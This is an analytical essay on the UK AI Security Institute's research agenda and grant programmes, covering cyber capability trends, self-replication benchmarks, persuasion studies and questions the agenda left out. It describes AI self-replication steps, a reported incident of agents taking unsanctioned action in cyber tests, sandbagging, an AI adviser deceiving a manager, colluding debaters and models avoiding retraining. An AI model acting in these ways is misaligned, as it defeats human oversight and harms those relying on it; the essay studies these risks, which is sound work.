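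The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Over a year, tasks would become nearly three times as long at the slower rate and nearly six times as long at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

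Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and estimated that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Its method and the institute's both come from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, so any fault in the method would affect both estimates. The institute's test is also close to its limit, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

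The institute also has to track open-weight models to learn who could use these abilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best of them, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. This gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have before anyone can run a comparable model without safeguards. Such estimates are much more useful to a government than the general observation that models have hidden abilities, because the NCSC can use them in its advice to businesses.

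The general observation is still useful for dangers that nobody has foreseen. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a constantly changing set of tests that would also look for abilities nobody had yet observed. A threat model starts from a harm that somebody can describe, so it may miss an ability with no known criminal use.

### Working backwards from loss of control

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote much less about power-seeking. They noted that AI systems sometimes develop unintended goals, such as self-preservation or seeking power, and suggested that researchers try to detect and reduce them. They didn't describe how such a goal would lead to a disaster. The institute borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries meant for working out how an accident could happen before it does.

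Fault tree analysis, which nuclear engineers use, has two main kinds of junction. At an AND, the event above happens only if every event below it happens. At an OR, any one event below is enough. Suppose a reactor loses cooling if its main pump and its backup pump both fail, and the backup fails if its motor breaks or its power supply goes down. If the yearly chances are 1 per cent for the main pump, 2 per cent for the motor and 3 per cent for the power supply, the chance that the backup fails is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 5 per cent. The chance that both pumps fail is about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000.

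That figure assumes the failures are independent. If a flood could stop both pumps, the figure would be far too low, so engineers look for causes that several branches share. The tree also shows where a remedy would help. For example, better motor maintenance does little if the power supply is more likely to fail.

Some accidents happen even though no part breaks. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, the commands sent and the information returned. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, given when it is unsafe, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time.

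The AI Security Institute expected control diagrams to be the most effective way to find weak points at AI companies. The approach suits these companies because a person's ability to halt an AI system depends on getting accurate information in time. Train doors also depend on accurate information. Opening them is safe at a platform but dangerous between stations, so door software that works as designed can still cause an accident if a sensor wrongly reports that the train has stopped.

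Neither method transfers completely. A pump manufacturer has years of failure records, but nobody has a comparable record for loss of control over AI, and the institute put no probabilities in its agenda. It instead asked which abilities a system would need, and broke each broad ability into smaller ones in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows that never loop back. Unlike in a simple tree, one small ability in this graph can contribute to several larger ones. For instance, being able to make a payment might help a system both obtain computing power and keep it.

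The institute's most developed set of tests for such abilities is RepliBench, its 2025 benchmark for self-replication. It divides the task into four parts: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping the copy running. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by summer 2025, according to AISI.

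Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* called the rise one of the particularly concerning results. But a 60 per cent success rate on separate tests doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance of replication, because a system has to do everything in order and without being noticed. For example, a system with hypothetical success rates of 90, 80, 40 and 30 per cent on the four parts would average 60 per cent but complete the whole sequence about 9 per cent of the time. These rates follow the pattern the institute found, in which models do well at the early parts and struggle with the later ones. The tests are also simplified versions of the real actions, and the institute thought that current models would probably fail in real conditions.

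RepliBench measures whether a system could copy itself if it tried. The older question about power-seeking, whether it would try, remains in the institute's plans for propensity evaluations, which test what a model tends to do. These are harder to build because the behaviour may be very rare. If a model does something dangerous on average once in 10,000 runs, a tester who watches 1,000 runs has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it.

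By December 2025, the institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none. If the search caught every case, the true rate is probably below about one in 900. But the search relied on models' written reasoning, and the institute accepted that it might have missed some cases. In 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of the institute's own cyber evaluations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, although Out-Law News reported that the institute knew of no resulting harm.

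Breaking the danger into parts gave the institute a trend it can publish and update, but the tests cover only the routes its staff have thought of. Nobody has a reliable way to detect power-seeking, though one would help with any route.

### How much does a chatbot change someone's mind?

Persuasion was a small part of the 2021 list. Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned social manipulation as a possible malicious use of AI, and suggested software that flags unusual behaviour. The institute instead wanted to measure how much an AI system changes people's opinions and behaviour, which requires human participants.

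AISI announced on 4 December 2025 that *Science* had published its main study of AI persuasion. People gave their views on political issues, discussed them with a language model, and then gave their views again. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group. To test whether larger models are more persuasive, they gave open models of different sizes the same final stage of training, so that this stage could not explain the differences between them. They also trained some models to persuade, either by having them imitate persuasive conversations or by selecting the replies that another model predicted would be most persuasive.

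Larger models were more persuasive, but training for persuasion made more difference than size, and small open models with this training could rival much larger ones. A policy that covered only the largest models would therefore miss some of the most persuasive. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with checkable facts, but it also made the models' claims less accurate, especially those of the most persuasive models. Among the open models, larger ones made more accurate claims.

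A change of opinion during an experiment is only a step towards social harm, because outside experiments people choose whether to talk to a chatbot, and they also hear many other views. The institute therefore surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters. Of those who used chatbots, 32 per cent had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13 per cent of all eligible voters.

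In two randomised trials, the institute then compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more accurate information and less misinformation, by almost the same amount. AISI acknowledged that other studies had reached different conclusions. The trials tested chatbots that people consult for information, which pose a different risk from chatbots trained to persuade.

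The institute has also measured emotional attachment to chatbots. In a census-matched survey of 2,028 people, a third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. During one outage of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, a forum for its users received more than 30 times its usual number of posts, and many people described anxiety or lost sleep. The forum has about two million members, but those who post during an outage are probably among the most attached, so the posts can't show how common such reactions are.

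### Where does systemic safety begin?

In their 2021 list, Hendrycks and colleagues used "systemic safety" for dangers that an AI system's surroundings pose to it. They argued that a system is more likely to fail or be misdirected in an insecure or turbulent setting. The institute's societal resilience team studies the opposite effect, in which the spread of AI disrupts institutions. The institute also used the phrase "systemic safety" for a programme of grants worth up to £200,000 each, which it opened in October 2024, but this does not show that it took the question from the 2021 list.

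Both texts discuss overreliance on AI. The 2021 text warned that people who can't tell when to trust a model may defer to it too much, and it proposed building models whose stated confidence is accurate. The institute wanted to track overreliance across the population. Accurate confidence would help, but people might still stop checking a model that is usually right, or lose the skill to check it.

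The agenda similarly restated the risks from many interacting AI systems. Anwar and colleagues had listed them in 2024 as a separate safety problem. The institute divided them between two teams. The societal resilience team would model instability in markets and communications, and the capabilities post-training team would study groups of agents, mainly to learn how much more they can do together than one agent can alone.

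Tests of single agents can miss the first danger. Suppose ten trading agents each sell when a price falls 1 per cent below its opening level, and each sale lowers the price by another half a percentage point. One agent tested alone sells once and moves the price very little. When all ten are trading, the same fall makes them all sell, and the price drops by another five percentage points. Every agent has followed a sensible rule, so there is no attacker to stop or faulty model to withdraw.

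Labour market changes pose the same difficulty and are harder to measure in a laboratory. In February 2026 AISI described a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. Such a study can show that someone writes a report faster, but not whether the employer will then ask for more reports or hire fewer people, which matters more for economic stability.

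The institute has better evidence about what AI agents can do. Agents reach outside systems through tools, many of which use a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) evaluated 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and distinguished those that let an agent read data, those that help it analyse data, and those that let it act, for example by changing a file. Digital Watch's *Software development dominates AI agent tool usage* reports that most of the activity was in software development, but that there was a growing shift towards tools that act.

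An earlier study looked more closely at finance, part of the country's critical infrastructure. The institute sorted more than 1,000 finance-related services for agents into five levels of autonomy, from services that only supply data to those that let an agent carry out transactions. The share of new services that gave agents high autonomy grew between December 2024 and July 2025, and rose most sharply in the last month. The institute worked from public listings and did not check whether the services could do what their publishers claimed. A count of tools also can't show what went wrong when someone used one, or whether a person checked the transaction first.

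These figures are early warnings, and the institute set no thresholds for them. For cyber risks, officials can at least check whether a model completed an attack. Nobody has said what share of financial services would have to give agents high autonomy, or how many people would have to rely on AI for advice, before a minister should act. Slow changes also result from many separate decisions by firms and individuals, most of them reasonable on their own, so it is often not useful to ask who could do harm.

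The societal resilience team planned to identify mitigations "once we have an empirical understanding of these risks". Measuring first works for harms that people can reverse later, but it works less well for overreliance, because by the time researchers detect that a skill has been lost, few people may be left who can teach it.

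## Which questions did the agenda leave out?

The agenda leaves out eight of the 25 questions in the comparison. Ministers had publicly excluded one of them, bias and fairness, before the agenda appeared. The institute gave no reason for omitting the other seven. Some may not have met its selection criteria, and others may have been another public body's responsibility, but a few of the omissions have no obvious explanation. British public bodies have since funded research on at least two of the seven.

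### Bias and the change of name

Peter Kyle announced the AI Safety Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, less than three months before the agenda came out. His department said in its press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies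 for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which aims to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely.

Kyle's claim of continuity is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding promise. In 2023 Rishi Sunak said that the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" through to the most extreme ones, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed with Kyle and said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle and Hogarth could both be right if the institute never did much of the work on bias that Sunak had promised, but giving up that promise still narrowed its remit.

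In the written statement, Kyle described part of the excluded work as "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which is difficult. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to shortlist applicants from two groups of 100, with 50 qualified applicants in group A and 20 in group B. The system shortlists 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones in each group. It therefore shortlists 45 people from group A, of whom 89 per cent are qualified, and 24 from group B, of whom 67 per cent are qualified. The system shows no bias if we compare error rates, but a lot if we compare applicants' chances of being shortlisted or the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified. When the groups differ in how many people are qualified, an imperfect system can't treat them equally on all three measures.

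Testers could report all three figures and leave others to choose between the measures, since that choice is a legal and political judgement that a technical institute arguably shouldn't make. The institute already does this for persuasion, measuring how far a chatbot changes people's minds without ruling on how much change is acceptable.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, was the most prominent critic. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, who was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. He cited the finding of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that AI systems can amplify social and political biases. In his letter ten days after the announcement,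 Kyle cited the same report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Both men also claimed public support without citing a survey.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed the prospect that the UK institute would examine AI in defence. But she feared that superficial checks would approve systems before they were ready, and wanted the checks kept separate from industry partnerships. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the UK institute already paid too much attention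 to "narrow AI risk" and wanted it to become a centre for good practice in using AI.

The two supporters quoted in the press release, Hogarth and Anthropic head Dario Amodei, both had a stake in the institute. Anthropic signed a partnership with the government as part of the same announcement. Amodei said Anthropic would continue to work with the institute on evaluating what AI systems can do, and he did not mention bias.

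The division of labour is the weakest part of Kyle's case. The Fairness Innovation Challenge pays people to develop remedies, whereas the institute gets leading models before their release and has staff who know how to test them. Nothing in Kyle's description of his department's programmes suggests that they could test an unreleased model for bias. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, so the science secretary no longer answers for it, and the division of labour that Kyle described within one department now has to work across two.

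Birtwistle also feared that the institute would focus on a much narrower set of risks. He said there was still a need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. The agenda is broader than he expected, since it includes labour market shocks, overreliance and emotional attachment to chatbots, but it has no objective on inequality or the environment. The institute came closest to a question about fairness in its detective game, which it hoped would show whether some groups are easier for an AI to deceive.

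### Whose values should AI follow?

Dafoe, Hendrycks et al., and Anwar et al. all asked how to choose the values that AI systems should follow. Anwar et al. considered this difficult partly because people disagree about values, so a developer who chooses one set imposes it on everyone else.

Voting doesn't always resolve such disagreements. Suppose a chatbot could refuse a sensitive medical question, answer it with a warning, or answer it plainly. A third of the public prefers a refusal, then a warning. Another third prefers a warning, then a plain answer. The last third dislikes being lectured, so it prefers a plain answer, then a refusal. Two thirds then prefer refusal to a warning, two thirds prefer a warning to a plain answer, and two thirds prefer a plain answer to refusal, so whatever the chatbot does, a majority would rather it did something else.

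The institute wrote in the part of its agenda on autonomous systems that models may need to be "aligned sufficiently with human values", but did not say whose values. Its alignment team partly avoided the question by starting with honesty, because people with opposed values can all use a system that reports truthfully what it knows. But honesty does not determine what a system should do when one person's instruction would harm another.

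The institute has not explained this omission. A minister who didn't want it to decide what counts as bias would presumably not want it to choose values for chatbots either, but no minister said so. Another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has paid for some of the work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, lists ARIA among the funders of an approach that would fit AI systems to the roles and institutions in which people already work, without first writing down a fixed set of goals. The institute's survey of what people want from chatbots is also relevant, though it covers chatbots' manners more than their moral values.

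### Side effects and ideal agents

Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 how to stop a system from damaging things that its objective doesn't mention, such as a vase in a cleaning robot's path. Listing every kind of damage in advance is impractical, so they looked for a general way to make a system avoid disturbing its surroundings. The institute's agenda leaves this question out, and the institute gave no reason. The question has become more practical now that AI systems have begun to act on their own, as they did in the 2026 incident during the institute's cyber testing.

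ARIA has funded related work. The programme that Dalrymple describes in *Safeguarded AI* as "constructing safety by design" belongs to a family of approaches that provide a quantitative guarantee that an AI system's output meets a formal specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. If the specification forbids breaking the vase and the model includes the vase, the guarantee covers it. The guarantee does not cover objects that the specification and the model both omit, and Amodei and colleagues were worried about those objects.

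Agent foundations is a more abstract programme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, set it out in the mid-2010s. Its researchers argued that nobody could safely build a system much more capable than people without first understanding mathematically what it means to reason and decide well.

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would be certain of the trillionth digit of pi, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. A real system without time to calculate the digit should give each of the ten possible digits an equal chance, but the standard theory can't justify that answer. MIRI asked how to fill this gap, and how a system could trust an improved version of itself whose reasoning it can't follow in advance.

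The alignment team's method probably excluded agent foundations. UK AISI wanted problems that existing fields could take up, but much of that research aims to work out which concepts a new field would need.

The agenda left out agent foundations, but the institute soon took an interest in it. The Alignment Project, the institute's grant fund, includes a research area on how training shapes a system's behaviour in new situations. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes this area, and one of the dangers it covers is a hidden optimiser, a process inside a trained model that pursues its own aim. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is closer still to agent foundations. She wants a theory of intelligent agents that covers both people and AI systems and defines what it means for one to be aligned with another. Arb Research lists the institute and ARIA among the funders of her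 agenda. Her subject is very close to MIRI's, so British public money has gone to agent foundations.

### AI welfare

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or strongly agentic in the near future. Such systems might have interests of their own, and people could harm them. The paper did not claim that any current system was conscious or strongly agentic. It asked AI companies to acknowledge the issue, begin assessing their systems, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. In 2025 Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit, published its own research priorities for AI welfare.

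One of the hardest problems is finding evidence of whether a language model feels anything. A model learns from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so it will produce similar descriptions either way. Researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's statements about itself.

AI welfare falls outside the institute's criteria more clearly than any other omitted question. The institute looks for severe and widespread harm and for threats to national security. It doesn't define who can suffer the harm, but every risk in the agenda is to people or their institutions. The institute probably didn't omit AI welfare because it was unfamiliar with the topic, since Jacob Pfau, who helped write its safety case for debate, also co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*.

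The question of machine consciousness still touches the institute's work. Most British respondents to its survey thought that an AI system should not express emotions. Such a rule would protect lonely users from a chatbot that merely imitates affection, but it would also make a system's feelings harder to detect if it ever had any.

### Computing power, verification and a halt

Dafoe asked how countries might reach agreements about AI and keep them, and Reuel and colleagues asked for technical ways to check compliance. Much of this work concerns computing power, because the chips used to train the largest models are expensive, use a lot of electricity and are easier to count than software.

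Suppose several countries agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of its top speed, would reach that limit in about 29 days. An inspector who can count the chips and read the electricity meter can work out the most computation the site could have done in a month. But the owner may say the chips were answering customers' questions, and nobody has a well-tested way to distinguish that work from training without seeing confidential code and data. The inspector's count would also miss any chips at undeclared sites.

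None of the AI Security Institute's published objectives concerns how to check whether developers and other countries have adopted its standards. The institute's criteria do not explain this omission. An uncontrolled race to build dangerous systems could clearly threaten national security, and only governments can make and enforce agreements with one another. The institute also described international protocols as one of its three main routes to influence. It planned to turn research findings into standards and persuade developers and other countries to adopt them.

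MIRI, which had by then largely turned from agent foundations to policy, went further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher recommended that countries build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to restrict dangerous AI development and halt it worldwide, and listed research questions about how to build it. Their paper came out in the same month as the agenda, so it can't have influenced the agenda much. But Dafoe's broader question about ending a race between developers had been available since 2018.

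Whether to halt AI development is a decision for ministers, and the question would have fit poorly in a document that begins by describing AI as central to the government's plan for economic growth. No published text shows that ministers told the institute to avoid the subject. But how to check that a halt is working is a technical question, and most of the methods for checking a limit on computing power would apply to it. A government that opposes a halt could still want research on this, just as it might study how to detect a weapon it hopes nobody will build.

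The Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence would be natural places for such work, and neither would have to publish it. The institute's silence in May 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the government as a whole.

### Concentration of power

Dafoe listed robust totalitarianism among the ways AI could lead to catastrophe. He feared that advanced surveillance, persuasion and automated force might let a small group take control and keep it, because rulers would no longer depend on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers. The group could also be a company's leaders.

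The question meets the criteria for risks because the harm would be severe and widespread, and advanced AI would make it worse. The institute studies some of the tools such a group might use, including persuasion at scale, but it generally treats the people who misuse AI as criminals, hostile states or other outsiders. Its work on data poisoning could help reveal that an attacker had planted a hidden behaviour in a model. If a developer secretly trained its own model to favour the company's owners, the technical problem would be similar, but the developer would control the training records and could decide what testers saw.

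The institute has not explained this omission either, and it is unclear whether it should have taken up the question. A government could itself misuse such power, and the institute works closely with Britain's security services. Academics, courts and Parliament are better placed to study how a state might abuse AI. But the institute is well placed to study abuse by companies, because it can examine unreleased models that most academics can't.

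### How much were others doing?

The institute's choices would matter less if other researchers were already working on the omitted questions. The *Shallow review* lists papers and posts in each area of research for the year to the end of November 2025.

| Area in the review | Outputs listed | In the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | No |
| Tiling agents, or how a system can modify itself and keep its goals | 4 | No |
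| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | No |
| Aligning AI to people with different values | 9 | No |
| Aligning AI to human roles and institutions | 8 | No |
| Aligning AI to a social contract | 8 | No |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 4 | Yes |
| Debate | 6 | Yes |
| AI control | 22 | Yes |
| Capability evaluations | 34 | Yes |

The three areas on the theory of agents have 20 outputs in total, and the three on values have 25. Both totals are below the 34 for capability evaluations but above the 10 for asymptotic guarantees and debate, where the institute's alignment team concentrated. The team had chosen a neglected approach, but the areas it passed over also had few people working in them. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of three people worked full time on the learning-theoretic agenda and 5 to 10 on asymptotic guarantees, compared with more than 100 on capability evaluations.

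The counts are rough because Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and let the same work appear in several places. A commenter on the review reported that three outputs listed for the commenter's group had correct links but invented titles, probably written by a language model, so the titles are less reliable than the counts.

Arb Research also left out policy, AI rights and most research on restraining AI development, and its review has no category for bias. The review therefore can't show how much work others were doing on AI welfare, computing power, a halt to AI development or the concentration of power. These are among the questions missing from the agenda where a government's decision to stay out might matter most.

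### Politics or limited staff?

Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) presents the renaming as part of a turn away from safety and towards the United States' new priorities. In the week of the Munich announcement, both countries had refused to sign the AI declaration at a summit in Paris. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security.

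The timing partly supports the charge. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, before the United States renamed its own in June, so it was not copying that decision, but it may have been responding to views the American administration had already made clear. The charge also fits bias much better than the other omissions. Ministers put the exclusion of bias in writing, but they did not mention agent foundations, AI welfare or the verification of agreements, and the lists by companies and academics leave out some of the same questions. The 2016 and 2021 lists also set fairness aside, without any minister requesting it. But those decisions only limited the scope of a paper, whereas Kyle was withdrawing a commitment that an earlier government had made to the public.

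Defenders of the agenda can reply that a body with limited staff should do what others cannot. This argument works well for value choice and agent foundations, which academics and nonprofits can study without secret information or unreleased models. It also fits the institute's use of grants to support work that its own staff don't do. When it announced the Alignment Project, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates".

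The staffing argument does not justify leaving out bias, because Kyle argued that bias was other people's job, not that the institute was short of staff. The institute also has access to unreleased models, which others lack, so the staffing argument is a reason for it to test for bias. The argument does not justify leaving out verification either. Companies have little incentive to pay for ways of inspecting themselves, academics have no data centres to practise on, and an agreement between states would need inspectors whom governments trust. If the institute had chosen its questions only by asking what others could not do, verification should have been near the top of the list.

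## What did the institute ask for when it wrote for other readers?

Besides the agenda, the institute published three documents that described work it wanted done, each for a narrower group of readers. Because the institute wrote all four, comparing them helps show how much a document's form depends on its readers.

| Document | Readers | Arranged by | What the institute wanted from them |
|---|---|---|---|
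| Post on technical solutions, March 2025 | Recruits and grant applicants | The institute's three solutions teams | A job or grant application |
| Research agenda, May 2025 | Research bodies, funders, possible partners | Risks, measurement and solutions | Work on the same problems |
| Alignment Project research areas, August 2025 | Researchers in eleven fields | Academic discipline | A project proposal |
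| Post on best practice, October 2026 | Companies that build the most advanced models | Challenges, practices and joint work | Safer ways of developing AI |

### A post for recruits

The institute published *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* on 11 March 2025, eight weeks before the agenda. It warned that the gap between AI systems' capabilities and the measures available to make them safe was "growing fast", and invited readers to help close it. Research scientists and engineers could apply to join its safeguards, control and alignment teams. Academics and non-profits could apply to its new Challenge Fund for grants of up to £200,000.

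The document is organised around the institute's vacancies, with a heading for each team and three topics under each heading. Most topics take only a few lines. The document covers only misuse and loss of control, apart from a single phrase about other effects that might destabilise society. The agenda soon gave those effects a risk domain and a team.

The safeguards topics are the clearest guide for a newcomer. For a model that a company runs on its own computers, the institute named four protections: training the model to be safe, monitoring the system around it, restricting who gets which version, and quickly repairing weaknesses. The last three become largely impossible once a developer publishes the model's weights. Applicants interested in open-weight models could therefore see that their projects had to either change the model or help society cope with its misuse.

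The alignment topics were more abstract. The institute asked how to reward good behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge, how to rule out hidden patterns in the errors that remain after training, and how much alignment research AI systems could do themselves.

The post does not mention honesty or safety cases, although the agenda's alignment work depends on both. The team had probably not changed direction in eight weeks. It published the safety case sketch behind that part of the agenda in the same May, and such a paper usually takes longer than eight weeks to write. An engineer deciding whether to apply needs to know which problems are open, and can learn later how they fit into one argument.

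### A list for eleven disciplines

The institute's next call went well beyond the AI safety field. It launched the Alignment Project, a fund open to any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team in the world, on 30 July 2025, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. The fund began with more than £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and it offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

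To guide applicants, the institute published a list of research areas. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the version on a forum for AI safety researchers, has eleven headings, which run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical:

1. Information theory and cryptography
2. Computational complexity theory
3. Economic theory and game theory
4. Probabilistic methods
5. Learning theory
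6. Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
7. Cognitive science
8. Interpretability
9. Benchmark design and evaluation
10. Methods for post-training and elicitation
11. AI control, including monitoring and red teaming (testing a defence by attacking it)

In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI advised readers to go straight to their own field, so a cryptographer could turn to cryptography without learning how the institute divides up its work. It defined the fund's scope by two questions: how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they may attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

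The institute deliberately picked areas it thought were underrated, so it hoped the list would be a novel contribution. *notes on uk aisi alignment project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that the list was unusual, calling it "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

The institute was also willing to fund ideas from elsewhere, and it referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. This is a documented link between the institute and two of the developers whose lists came before the agenda, but it dates from almost three months after the agenda, so it cannot show where the agenda's questions came from. Anthropic also helped to pay for the fund, and UK AISI lists Redwood's founder, Buck Shlegeris, among its expert advisers.

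### How a safety worry becomes an economist's question

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* covers four topics. Each topic has a summary of the problem, the reason it matters, example questions and suggested reading. The paper has 14 example questions in total, more than twice the number of alignment objectives in the agenda.

One of the four topics starts from the worry that a capable AI system may tell people whatever serves its own ends. Economists have long studied the same situation between people, where a sender knows something and a receiver has to decide. The institute pointed economists to several models, including one from a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which the sender chooses a rule for what to reveal and the receiver knows the rule.

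Suppose an AI system reviews 100 software updates, of which 60 are safe and 40 have a flaw. A manager will install an update only if it is at least 80 per cent likely to be safe, because one flawed update does as much harm as four safe ones do good. The system's goal is to get as many updates installed as possible. Without advice, the manager installs none, since only 60 per cent are safe. If the system reports honestly, the manager installs the 60 safe ones.

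The system can do better for itself by approving all 60 safe updates and 15 flawed ones. Of the 75 it approves, exactly 80 per cent are safe, so the manager still has reason to install them, even knowing the rule. But the harm from the 15 flawed updates cancels the benefit of the 60 safe ones, so the manager is no better off than without an adviser.

If the manager could promise to install only updates at least 95 per cent likely to be safe, the system would do best to let through just three flawed ones, and the manager would keep most of the benefit. The promise is hard to keep, though, because an update that is 90 per cent likely to be safe is still worth installing. The institute asks economists what rules would make a deceptive adviser reveal more, for example by limiting the form its messages can take. It also asks how well the answer holds when whoever receives the advice makes mistakes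 or has several things to decide at once.

Economists usually treat the sender's preferences as fixed, but a developer can retrain an AI system in response to what it does. A system that knows this may behave in whatever way avoids being changed. The alignment team had a similar worry about exploration hacking, and the institute asks economists how a debate between two systems would change if the systems knew they could be retrained.

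#### Actions nobody has thought of

Another topic begins with the worry that a future system may be able to do things its designers did not anticipate. The institute builds on a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about contracts with someone whose options are partly unknown. He showed that the contract with the best worst case pays the person a fixed share of the output.

For example, a contractor has a method, known to the client, that earns the client £100 and costs the contractor £10 in effort. If she receives half the earnings, she gains £40. If she secretly knows another method, she will use it only if she expects to gain at least £40. Her half of the earnings must then average at least £40, and so must the client's. The client is guaranteed this minimum average without knowing anything about the other method.

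The guarantee fails if the contractor can do serious damage. Suppose another method takes no effort and earns £120 in 99 cases out of 100, but loses the client £10,000 in the remaining one. A contractor who takes half the gains and none of the losses makes about £59 on average, so he prefers this method, while the client loses about £41 on average. Carroll's result assumes that no such action exists. The institute cannot assume this about AI, so it asks which arrangement is best when the person in charge must weigh a lower chance of harm against a less useful system.

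The institute also asks about making systems short-sighted. A system might have to choose between finishing a task worth 10 points and acquiring a resource that will yield 3 points at every later step. If it values each step's reward at 90 per cent of the previous step's, the resource is worth 27 points and the system will take it. At 50 per cent, the resource is worth only 3 points, so the system will finish the task. A system that values only the present has no reason to gather power, but it also has no reason to spend an hour on planning that would save a day. The institute wants to know how much usefulness a developer would give up for this kind of safety.

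#### Systems that cooperate too well

Debate relies on two AI systems exposing each other's errors, so they must not protect each other. The institute refers economists to work on games between programs that can read each other's code. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two programs can sustain cooperation if each cooperates when the other's code is identical to its own and betrays it otherwise. Neither program's owner gains by changing its code, because the other program would then betray it.

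Economists usually count such cooperation as a success, but in a debate it could mean the judge hears no criticism. Opposed rewards should discourage it, since only one debater can win, but two systems that shared an aim outside the debate could still gain by not criticizing each other. The institute asks how to define independence precisely enough for methods that need independent systems to work as intended.

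Some of the 14 questions are closer to an answer than others. The Carroll question has a known theorem, a specific assumption to remove and a clear form of answer, but an economist asked how to model a "more intelligent" system must first decide what "more intelligent" means. Few of the questions come with a test of success like the one Open Philanthropy set for unlearning, so the fund's reviewers had to judge proposals by five general criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver.

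### Who answered

Applicants had six weeks to respond. In February 2026, the institute reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

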